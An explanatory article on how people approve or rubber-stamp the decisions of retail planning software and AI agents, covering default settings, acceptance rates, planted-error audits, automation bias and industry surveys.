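# Human approval in automated business planning: where it happens, how often it is real, and what has gone wrong

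## The planning loop and where people can intervene in it

Companies that sell physical goods must repeatedly decide how much of each product to buy, where to send it and what to charge. For decades they have given parts of this work to software called planning systems, which forecast demand, or propose or make decisions about stock, purchases or prices. Typically, a person can change or reject what the software proposes. How much control this gives them depends on the stage at which they can intervene and on what happens if they do nothing.

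The problem of scale is clearest in retail. In *Retail forecasting*, Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018) list the decisions that retailers base on sales forecasts. These range from where to open stores, which has consequences for years, to decisions that depend on how many units of one product a single store will sell in the coming days. A large chain may carry tens of thousands of products in hundreds of stores, which makes millions of combinations of product and store, too many for people to consider one by one.

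### One product, one week

A chilled lasagne in one supermarket can serve as an example. The quantities are invented, but the ordering arrangement is based on a real upmarket European chain, studied in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*. Orders there take two to four days to arrive, and each delivery has to last until the next possible one, one to seven days later.

The stock record shows 20 lasagnes on the shelf when the store closes on Monday, and the tills have logged every sale. These data don't commit the company to anything, but they can understate demand, because a product that has run out records no sales however many customers want it. Forecasting programs therefore estimate the lost sales, in the simplest case by assuming the product would have kept selling at the same rate as before it ran out.

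Overnight, the system forecasts demand for 37 lasagnes over the next five days: six a day until Thursday, nine on Friday and ten on Saturday. The forecast doesn't give anyone outside the company a claim on it. It may already affect work inside the company, though, because retailers also use demand forecasts to plan warehouse work, delivery routes and store staffing, as Fildes and colleagues point out.

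The system uses the forecast to work out a proposed order. Goods ordered now will arrive on Thursday before opening, and the next delivery comes on Sunday, so the stock has to last through Saturday. The system adds a reserve of seven to the 37 and subtracts the 20 in stock, which gives 24, or three cases of eight. This is a recommendation, and the company can still drop it at no cost.

That changes with the purchase order. In Oracle's retail software, an order records the payment terms, the earliest and latest delivery dates, and where ownership passes from seller to buyer. The contract between the two companies determines when the order becomes binding, which is usually when the supplier accepts it. After that, changing the order requires the supplier's consent or costs money. On Thursday the 24 lasagnes arrive, each with a use-by date. The stock count goes up, and the receipt can be matched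 against the supplier's invoice.

Suppose sales then run slow, and 16 lasagnes are left at noon on Saturday, some of them dated Sunday. Pricing software proposes a 30 per cent cut. The store can raise the price again the next day, but it can't recover the margin it gave up on lasagnes already sold. The reduced lasagnes sell quickly, and the tills log the sales. Unless the forecasting program has a record of the price cut, it will treat those sales as ordinary demand when it plans the following week.

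People's decisions affect later data in the same way. If the manager had cut Monday's order to a single case, the shelf would have emptied on Saturday morning and the tills would have recorded low sales for the day. Anyone who used those sales to estimate demand would order too little again.

Mistakes get steadily harder to correct along this loop. A planner can fix a wrong forecast with a few keystrokes, but a wrong delivery of chilled food has to be marked down or thrown away. Both Oracle and Microsoft put their main approval between the proposed order and the purchase order, the last point at which a mistake is still easy to correct.

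### Where a person can stand

Research has long treated automation as a matter of degree. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so "automated ordering" can mean that software only does the calculations or that it also sends the order. A person can hold any of six positions around these functions, and people in the same company often hold different ones.

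Some people intervene before an order exists, by setting goals and guardrails. A guardrail is a fixed limit on what the system may do, such as a maximum weekly price change. A goal can be as simple as the smallest number of lasagnes that makes a shelf look full. Oracle calls this number presentation stock, and its software uses it to calculate every order. Limits can also apply to staff. The same software lets head office cap how far a store may change a proposed quantity, either in units or as a percentage.

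Most people who hear that a human is in charge picture someone approving each decision. In the European chain, one designated user per product group in each store views every proposal and either adjusts or confirms it. The user sees the proposed number but not how the system reached it.

In batch approval, a person approves many decisions at once without examining each one. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, a help page for its supply-chain software, describes a "Firm all" button that turns every planned order on the current list into an actual order, regardless of which ones the user has selected. Users can also firm all orders that match a saved query. Microsoft warns that doing this uncritically can create "massive numbers" of unwanted orders and tells users to preview the selection first, but the order history may not show whether they did.

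Exception review narrows the work differently, by showing people only the decisions that the system or a rule flags. A nightly Oracle program, for example, compares new orders with suppliers' minimum quantities. If an order falls short, the program either holds it in worksheet status or deletes the part that falls short, depending on a setting. This kind of review catches only the errors its rule tests for, so a check on minimums will miss an order that is eight times too large.

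A person may instead have the right to override a decision, replacing it before it takes effect. *Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* concerns a retailer that automatically reorders stock for its stores to replace what has been sold, but lets category managers override the orders. The data cover more than 300,000 decisions by 60 managers over several months, or about 5,000 each, so a manager has to choose which decisions to examine.

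The last chance to intervene is an audit after the orders have gone out. By then it is too late to cancel the lasagnes, but an auditor can find out that a store has over-ordered every week since March and change the setting responsible. Auditors need records to do this, and companies delete them. Oracle's software, for example, includes several nightly programs that delete old replenishment results after a number of days chosen by the company.

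### The two defaults

Some of these positions are opt-in, meaning a recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, and others are opt-out, meaning it takes effect unless someone objects. The same product often offers both. Microsoft's customers can firm orders by hand, or they can enter a number of days and have the system firm every planned order dated within that window during its planning run. Entering zero turns off automatic firming. Oracle has four settings, from "Manual" to "Automatic", that determine whether the software creates an order and in what status.

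Suppose the store manager falls ill on Monday night, while the order for 24 lasagnes is awaiting review. Under opt-in, no lasagnes arrive on Thursday. The store has eight left that morning, sells six, and runs out early on Friday. If the forecast is right, it loses 17 sales by Saturday evening. Under opt-out, the lasagnes arrive on Thursday and the manager's absence doesn't affect customers.

If someone had entered the case size wrongly, the order would be for 24 cases. That is 192 lasagnes, nearly four weeks' sales, and they won't keep that long. An attentive manager would have caught the error. With the manager in bed, the opt-in store would again run short by 17, while the opt-out store would receive all 192 lasagnes and throw most of them away.

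When nobody reviews an order, a design that requires approval leaves the store with too little stock, while an opt-out design leaves it with far too much if the proposal is wrong. If a lasagne costs the store €2.50 and sells for €4, the 17 lost sales cost about €25 in margin, and the surplus of 168 costs up to €420. On those figures, a store that never reviews its orders does better with opt-out as long as fewer than roughly one order in sixteen goes wrong this badly. The balance is different for other goods. Surplus tinned tomatoes cost little because they keep, whereas a hospital that runs out of a drug loses much more than the margin on it.

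The default also affects what people can later learn from the records. Under opt-in, an acceptance shows at least that somebody pressed a button, but under opt-out the record is the same whether someone agreed or nobody looked. An acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that take effect unchanged or within a stated tolerance, counts both as acceptance. Rent-setting software has a similar opt-out arrangement called auto-accept, which puts recommendations into effect without review if they fall within preset limits.

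Many real systems combine the two. Suppose the chain uses automatic ordering, but the three cases fall short of the supplier's minimum, so the nightly program puts the order on hold. The order then waits for a manager who isn't there, and the shelf empties even though the store's ordering is officially automatic. The opposite mistake, assuming that a person approved an order when only the program did, is at least as likely. The program that checks the minimums also approves the orders that pass, so an order can be marked "approved" in the company's records without a person having approved it.

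### Three kinds of planning software

Statistical forecasting only produces numbers about the future. The simpler methods extend past sales, giving recent weeks more weight and adjusting for the season; others add prices and promotions, or use machine learning to find patterns across many products. None of them can account for facts missing from their data. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a model that predicts who will go to the cinema. However good the model is on average, someone who knows that a person has broken a leg can beat it. Someone who knows about a planned promotion or a supply shortage can likewise improve on a sales forecast, provided the model doesn't already include that information. Forecasts also depend on how the company scores them. Fildes and colleagues note that for products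 that sell only now and then, a forecast of zero every day often gets the best score on mean absolute error, a common measure. A planner who ordered by that forecast would never stock the product.

Optimisation turns a forecast into a decision by weighing costs. The textbook example is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must choose how many newspapers to stock before knowing the day's demand. If each missed sale costs *u* and each unsold unit costs *o*, the best stock level is the one that covers demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). A missed lasagne sale costs €1.50 in margin, and a leftover sold at a reduced €1.50 loses €1, so the ratio is 0.6. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight, the reserve is about two lasagnes. If someone at head office then adds €2.50 to the cost of each missed sale for lost goodwill, the ratio rises to 0.8 and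 the reserve to about seven. Monday's order, rounded to the nearest case, goes from two cases to three. The person who entered the €2.50 has changed lasagne orders in every store, possibly without looking at any of them.

Language-model agents are newer. An agent is an AI system, here usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It might read a supplier's email about a shortage, look up the stock, run a forecasting program, write back to negotiate and place an order. In older software, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps, so there is an obvious place for an approval between the proposed order and the purchase order. An agent works out much of its sequence as it goes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and argue for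 controls at the moment of action as well as controls over what data the system can reach. For a buying agent, this means deciding which tools, including email, it may use without approval, since an email can also commit the company if the supplier reasonably takes it for an order.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Field experiments give the best evidence about cause. A company changes the arrangement for some stores or products, leaves others alone, and compares the results. For example, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) uses a field experiment to study how an automatic ordering system affects what store managers order. The findings may not apply elsewhere, because each experiment covers one company for a limited period, and that company probably has better data and more curiosity than most.

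Studies of company records are more common and often larger. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), by van Donselaar and colleagues, used orders, shipments and till data for 19,417 combinations of product and store. Such records show what managers did when their decisions had real consequences, but rarely why. A manager who cut an order may have known something the software did not. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* had no information on the individual users and could not disclose the algorithm, which belongs to the software provider that took part. In a laboratory study, Feddersen recruited people online to adjust forecasts of Walmart sales, which allows a clean comparison of screen designs but tells us little about someone who has run the same store for ten years. Published results may also overstate the benefits of new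 methods. Fildes and colleagues suspect publication bias behind much of the evidence for complex forecasting models, which researchers have often tested on only tens of products.

Court records can contain material that no company would publish, such as internal emails, software settings and testimony under oath, but they differ in how much they prove. A complaint is one side's allegation. An American judge who refuses to dismiss a case at the outset has generally assumed that the alleged facts are true, not found that they are. Settlements usually come without an admission. Lawyers choose which internal documents to use, so even genuine ones may give an incomplete picture.

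A listed company's annual report deserves more trust than a vendor's success story because the company can face legal action if the report is misleading. Automation figures from either source need to state what they are a percentage of, since "90 per cent automated" could refer to orders, products or money spent. Product manuals reliably describe which settings exist but don't show how many customers use them.

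Surveys cover companies that disclose nothing else, but their answers reflect what managers believe or are willing to report. For example, a buyer who glances down the list every morning and presses "Firm all" may honestly answer that a person reviews every order.

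## How to tell review from rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approval by someone who would not have noticed if the decision had been wrong. Companies usually have the acceptance rate to hand, but a rate of 97 per cent could mean either that nobody is looking or that the system is good. To tell which, they need to know how often the system is wrong and which of its recommendations people reject.

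### What a 97 per cent acceptance rate can mean

Let *r* be the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, counting changes as rejections. Let *b* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good ones that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

*r* = *b*·*c* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

The first term is the errors caught and the second is the false alarms. If 5 per cent of recommendations are bad and the reviewer rejects 3 per cent, at least three very different reviewers fit the figures. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are bad, and on average the results look like this:

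| Reviewer | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected | Bad ones that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only bad ones | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 of 950 | 20 |
| Rejects at random | 1.5 of 50 (3%) | 28.5 of 950 (3%) | 48.5 |
| Rejects only good ones | 0 of 50 | 30 of 950 (about 3.2%) | 50 |

All three reviewers accept 97 per cent of recommendations, but the first removes more than half of the errors. The second does no better than rejecting recommendations at random. The third does harm by approving every bad recommendation and rejecting 30 good ones, whose replacements are probably worse.

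A low acceptance rate is no easier to interpret. A reviewer who accepts 70 per cent of a system's recommendations rejects 300 in every 1,000. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, at least 250 of those rejected recommendations were good. If it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, all 300 could have been errors, with another 100 errors accepted. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates and advises companies to read individual cases alongside the numbers.

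The acceptance rate does limit how high *c* can be. A reviewer can't catch more errors than they make rejections, so *c* is at most *r*/*b*, which is 60 per cent in the example. If the reviewer rejects nothing, *c* is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair if the operator has reviewed enough recommendations. But if only one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, someone who has reviewed 200 has an 82 per cent chance of having seen no bad ones.

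*b* is rarely known, because a company that could tell which recommendations were bad would fix them. Companies also define acceptance differently. The rent-software company RealPage counts changes within a set tolerance as acceptance, so a reviewer could change every number slightly and still have a high acceptance rate.

### Two thousand order lines

The easiest thing to check is whether the planner had enough time. Thirty seconds is about enough to look at an order line's stock, the last few weeks' sales and any planned promotion. At that rate, approving 2,000 lines takes almost 17 hours. An eight-hour day without breaks allows 14 seconds per line, and a single hour allows less than two seconds.

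Nobody examines 2,000 orders one by one in an hour, but a quick scan can still catch an order for 24 cases in a column of threes and fours. If the system had no record of a promotion and ordered three cases instead of six, however, the order would look normal. The work is more manageable in the European supermarket chain. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* notes that people in such jobs deal with hundreds of products a day. At 30 seconds each, 300 products take two and a half hours.

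Exception review reduces the planner's workload. If a rule flags 5 per cent of the 2,000 lines, the planner can review those 100 lines in 50 minutes. But if the rule flags only 70 per cent of the bad orders and the planner catches 80 per cent of those, together they catch 56 per cent of the bad orders. The share of cases that need human review can also vary considerably between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies. The two systems compared differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach the same reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2 per cent of cases and the other for 29.6 per cent.

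Timing records are better at disproving review than at proving it. Two seconds per decision is too short for any real examination, but a screen may stay open for a minute only because the planner is on the phone. People can also look straight at the right figure without taking it in.

### Planting errors

A company can measure *c* directly by planting errors. An auditor mixes wrong recommendations with the real ones, counts how many of the wrong ones the reviewer stops, and withdraws the missed ones before they reach a supplier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such tests over time and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate.

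If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the system really makes, because a reviewer who spots absurd quantities may still miss a forgotten promotion. They also have to be rare, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, an effect that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mentions as a limit on its own experiment. A test in which one order in five is wrong will therefore probably overstate the share of errors the reviewer catches in normal work.

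Results from people supervising AI coding agents suggest that reviewers can miss many errors even when they are trying to catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose output contained a planted defect that produced no error message. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants noticed the defect, corrected it and checked the correction in 27.8 per cent of cases in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second. Some ran a check that could have exposed the defect and still didn't resolve it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants, and adds that people were confident while missing the defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

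Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in other settings too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what a computer-using agent had done. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they were not noticeably more accurate. A company that measured only review time or user satisfaction would have considered the display a success.

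Two other checks don't require planting anything. Reviewers can record their own decisions before seeing the system's, at least for a sample of orders, which shows how often they would have disagreed. Alternatively, an auditor can recheck a random sample of accepted decisions. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of accepted decisions are wrong, the auditor needs to check about 300 and find no errors. *Counting the Bandages* gives the general rule that the sample size should be roughly three divided by the error rate one is willing to tolerate.

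### Whether the overrides help

Comparing the results of overridden and accepted decisions can be a misleading way to judge overrides, because people don't override at random. A store manager might follow the system in ordinary weeks and override it when there is a street festival. If the orders miss actual demand by an average of five lasagnes in ordinary weeks and 12 in festival weeks, the overrides look bad. But if the system's own orders would have missed by 20 in festival weeks, the overrides were a clear improvement.

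The fix is to compare each override with what would have happened without it. This is often possible for forecasts, because the software keeps its original number and the company later learns what it sold. It is harder for orders, because a store that runs out of a product can't tell how much more it would have sold. Prices are harder still, because nobody observes how much would have sold at the price the manager rejected. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* dealt with the problem statistically, by jointly modelling the decision to cut an order and the chance of running out. Its results depend on how well the model captures the managers' reasons.

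An experiment gets around this by blocking a random selection of overrides, so that the system's recommendation takes effect instead. Because the selection is random, the difference in results between blocked and allowed overrides is due to the overrides. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) recounts field experiments on overrides at a car-parts retailer, and Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some human price changes in a study of 32,000 products. Neither kind of experiment reveals the errors that people accepted. A manager whose every override earns money may still approve nine in ten of the system's bad orders, so a company also needs planted errors or audits.

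### Packers who pick a bigger box

Even a harmful override may have a good reason. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouse packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Software tells the packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to minimise wasted space. They departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, usually by taking a larger box.

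Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. Information deviations happen when workers know something the algorithm doesn't and so have a better solution. For example, the algorithm didn't account for whether items could be folded or squashed, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. Complexity deviations happen when workers can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. Many oddly shaped items may fit in the recommended box in theory but take a lot of fiddling to pack, and a bigger box saves the effort.

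The researchers then changed the algorithm to allow for the second kind. The new version used machine learning to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and recommended a larger one from the start. Sun and colleagues report that the experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018, involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, and randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an article from the business school of one of the researchers, reports that the time saved outweighed any extra cost of larger boxes and puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

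Packers accepted more recommendations in this experiment because the recommendations had moved closer to what they were going to do anyway. The packers had not become any more or less careful. The result also complicates the formula, which works only if everyone agrees on what a bad recommendation is. A packer who picked a bigger box rejected a good recommendation if the measure is wasted space, but may have rejected a bad one if the measure is packing time.

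*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* applies the same distinction to store orders, where it is harder to draw. If a smaller box closes, that proves the packer was right, but a manager who orders fewer lasagnes may have heard about roadworks outside the store or may just dislike the number. The study therefore looked for circumstances in which a mistake is likely, such as when a manager cuts an order soon after the product has run out.

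### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and neglect other evidence. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag, or to follow a wrong instruction even when better information is in front of them.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that became a standard reference. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep it on target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid missed an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

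Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, or 41 per cent, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the group without it. They gave 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the different errors are, and in a cockpit the rare ones can be fatal.

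The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, yet they still failed to check it. Professional pilots in a simulator showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking planners how much they trust their software is therefore unlikely to reveal how well they check it.

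Later studies found the effect in experts using AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system that gave deliberately wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The paper also cites a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whatever the label, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be deference to advice of any kind.

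The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the effect also varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which a person and an AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Trusting it too little

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named it and traced one of its causes in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some began with 15 practice rounds that showed them a statistical model's performance, their own, or both, while a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend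 on the model's next ten predictions or on their own.

The model was better in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the tasks with business students, and almost twice as large in a task about air passengers. But participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 83 per cent saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but their own larger mistakes mostly didn't lower their confidence in themselves.

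*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That alone may be a good reason for companies to allow overrides, but it makes the records harder to interpret, because many small changes may reflect a wish to have some say and contain no information about demand.

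By contrast, other researchers found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, an effect they call algorithm appreciation. Two large reviews from 2025 suggest that the preference depends on context. *AI aversion or appreciation?* combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People had a small preference for AI, of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they tended to prefer humans. *Not all AI is created equal*, which covers consumers, found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations but argues that it changes quickly and often results from how researchers set up their studies. A store manager seems likely to favour AI for ordering lasagne, unless they believe their customers are unlike any other store's.

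Planners work under conditions that encourage both biases. Almost every sales forecast is off by some amount, so they keep seeing the kind of mistakes that put people off the model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. They also review long lists of mostly sound proposals, much as the students in the flight simulator worked with a mostly reliable aid. A manager who remembers throwing away lasagnes may trim a good order and, a minute later, confirm one with a mistyped case size. In the formula, *f* rises and *c* falls, and the acceptance rate may not change.

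## What companies report about how much software decides alone

Surveys are the only evidence that covers many companies, and vendors, consultants and analysts published many of them in 2025 and 2026. Few measured how many decisions take effect without approval. Most covered what managers want or plan, whether AI has produced benefits, or what companies allow their software to do without a person, and the results often appear under headlines about autonomy.

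### One company, three answers

Suppose a supermarket chain orders 10,000 lines a week. Its supply chain director tells an interviewer that a person should approve every order. The ordering software automatically firms the 7,000 lines that fall within its time window, leaving 3,000 for a planner to approve. The planner examines 100 of these and presses "Firm all" for the rest. The share of lines that people approve is therefore 100 per cent by the director's preference, 30 per cent by the software's settings, and 1 per cent if only the lines the planner examines are counted.

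Senior managers can say in a questionnaire what they want, but their answers are poor evidence of what their reviewers do. A director knows how much they want software to decide alone, but may not know the current settings, because someone in another department may have changed the time window years ago. Even the planner may not know how many bad orders get through, and finding out takes audits or planted errors.

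### Planning leaders

RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) contains the most direct question about approval. RELEX sells planning software and surveyed more than 500 supply chain leaders in its own market of retail, wholesale and manufacturing. Some 54 per cent preferred that the software make suggestions and planners decide which to adopt. Only 10 per cent trusted AI with critical decisions without human review, although 67 per cent had more confidence in AI than a year earlier.

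The first two figures measure preference. RELEX doesn't quote the question in its article, and it describes the 10 per cent both as people who trust AI with critical decisions and as people who are comfortable letting it make "some decisions solo". Many managers who would refuse the first might accept the second. Ordering three cases of lasagne isn't a critical decision, so a director could truthfully answer with the cautious majority even if nobody reviews most of the chain's orders.

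The word "AI" also makes surveys harder to interpret. In the same survey, 15 per cent of respondents said they had no plans to adopt any AI in their supply chain. RELEX, whose own products have relied on a specialised form of AI for 20 years, suspects that some of them already use it, because people tend to think of AI only as chatbots. A retailer whose stores have reordered automatically since 2010 may not count that as AI. If so, surveys about AI miss much of the ordering that software already does alone.

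RELEX sells automation, and its commercial interest in the trust figure is mixed. A low figure is unflattering to the company, but a finding that most customers are still hesitant also suits its sales pitch. RELEX argues in the article that the real returns will come with automation and that companies not adopting it are losing ground.

The consultancy BCG surveyed 181 planning leaders in the last quarter of 2025 for *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026). It asked which uses of technology had delivered the most value in their organisation, and respondents could choose as many as applied. Dashboards and reporting came first with 74 per cent, and 41 per cent chose exception management and alerts. About one in five chose planning automation and optimisation engines, and 7 per cent chose agents or generative AI.

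The 7 per cent doesn't measure how many companies use agents, let alone how many let them act alone, because some companies may use agents that have disappointed them and others may have automated their ordering so long ago that nobody thinks to list it. Garro and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous planning is still an aspiration and that even advanced adopters keep people involved. They base this partly on interviews and on BCG's own consulting work, and BCG advises companies on these projects.

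Their report is more useful on practice, where it relies on that consulting experience. More than 70 per cent of the surveyed companies had invested in an advanced planning system, but BCG finds that only a fraction of the planners meant to use these systems do so consistently, and that many go back to spreadsheets. One medical technology company had entered delivery times and capacity limits that didn't match its operations. The system's plans repeatedly set production too high, and planners had to correct them by hand. After the company fixed these inputs and its forecasting process, the demand figure in the system fell by about $100 million. Those planners were reviewing the plan, but a survey that asked only whether a person approves it would have counted them the same as someone who presses "Firm all".

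Expectations can also be misreported as results. According to BCG's *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (May 2026), only about 30 per cent of companies report measurable value from AI in planning. A chart beside this claim shows seven uses of AI, led by the automatic correction of product and supplier records at 30 per cent. Garro and colleagues had published the same seven percentages in February, as the shares of the same 181 people who thought each use could transform their organisation.

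The May document also gives a 44 per cent adoption rate for AI in supply chains, from a separate BCG study with 1,250 respondents. BCG adds that most of these deployments are copilots (assistants that answer questions or draft suggestions) and narrowly focused automation. A company can adopt AI in this sense while people still make every decision.

Two other surveys of planning leaders did not measure approval, though headlines about them may suggest otherwise. The analyst firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 509 supply chain leaders between July and October 2025. Of these, 55 per cent expected agents to reduce the need for entry-level hires, and 51 per cent expected overall job cuts. If these forecasts come true, companies may have fewer people to check orders, or they may cut data-entry jobs and keep the people who check orders.

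The other is a master's thesis survey from spring 2026, which Walbert describes in *Agentic AI in Supply Chain Planning*. Walbert runs the PMI institute in Munich, which trains supply chain staff, and recruited 104 professionals from her own network. They rated the potential of agents in planning at 4.22 out of 5 on average, and about 90 per cent saw high or very high potential. Only around 2 per cent said their company had fully integrated its planning data. The integration figure is more relevant to autonomy than the ratings, because somebody has to make up for the data the software can't access.

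### Purchasing leaders

The gap between interest and use is clearer in purchasing, where one survey asked about both. Zycus, which sells purchasing software, published the survey, which the research firm Foundry conducted among 240 senior procurement leaders. Of the respondents, 82 per cent were open to having AI agents negotiate purchases for them, and 6 per cent were already doing it. Being open to something is a weak preference because it commits nobody. The 6 per cent figure is closer to practice, but it doesn't show whether a person approves the deal before it binds the company. Zycus is unusually frank for a vendor in noting that the survey's headline figure for maturity is an "aspirational upper bound".

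Figures on the use of agents in general are much higher. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported on a survey of over 200 purchasing executives at businesses with annual revenue above $500 million. Of these executives, 85 per cent were piloting or using AI and 73 per cent had begun deploying agents. The survey came from ORO Labs, which sells a tool that purchasing teams use to build their own agents.

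The following year, ORO Labs and another vendor, Fairmarkit, sponsored Ardent Partners' *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1* (2026), a survey of 311 chief procurement officers and other senior leaders. According to ORO Labs' page about the results, *AI Rising 2026*, 67 to 84 per cent of organisations plan to deploy agents within the next two to three years. This is odd, because nearly three quarters had already begun in 2025. Some may be planning further agents, and the two samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that "agent" covers very different things. A program that answers employees' questions about the travel policy can count as an agent, and so can one that picks a supplier and places the order, but only the second raises a question about approval.

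Gibson (2026), in *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign*, reports Gartner findings that 63 per cent of senior procurement leaders expect AI to improve performance significantly within three years, while 25 per cent have redesigned jobs because of it. The Global Supply Chain Council (2026), in *Procurement Is Buying AI and Forgetting to Redesign the Jobs*, notes that the figures come from two surveys, with 213 and 134 procurement respondents, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups. Even so, it suggests that some buyers may have to check a system's recommendations on top of an unchanged workload, in which case they will probably check them quickly.

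### What the software may do without a person

The surveys that come closest to covering settings are mostly about business software in general. One is *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) from Zapier, which sells automation tools. The 45 per cent combines executives who reserve human oversight for high-stakes work with those who have no oversight at all, and these are very different policies. The first is a form of exception review, and how well it works depends on who decides what counts as high stakes. An order for 24 lasagnes would surely not qualify, and neither would the same order with the case size entered wrongly, unless a rule checked the quantity.

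The news site VentureBeat asked companies with autonomous agents whether they let the agents change live software based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56 per cent in August 2026 either allowed some such changes or were preparing their systems to allow them within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. Because the question combines current practice with plans, the answers do not show how many companies had actually removed the human check. It is unlikely that companies rebuilt their systems fast enough to explain a 19-point fall in one month. Some may have dropped their plans, or the two rounds may have reached different companies.

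*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of companies in another VentureBeat survey couldn't stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. This spending is the cost of running the AI, not the purchases it makes. The result still matters for oversight, because a person who is supposed to step in needs a way to do so before the bill arrives.

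### How far agents go before a person steps in

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, because they know the settings better than executives do. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and the team also interviewed 20 teams. The main survey results cover 86 systems in live or pilot use, most often in technology, finance and corporate services. One question was how many steps the agent takes on its own before a user intervenes. Of the 60 people who answered it for a deployed system, 68 per cent said ten or fewer, including 47 per cent who said fewer than five.

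Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and at events for people who build agents. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

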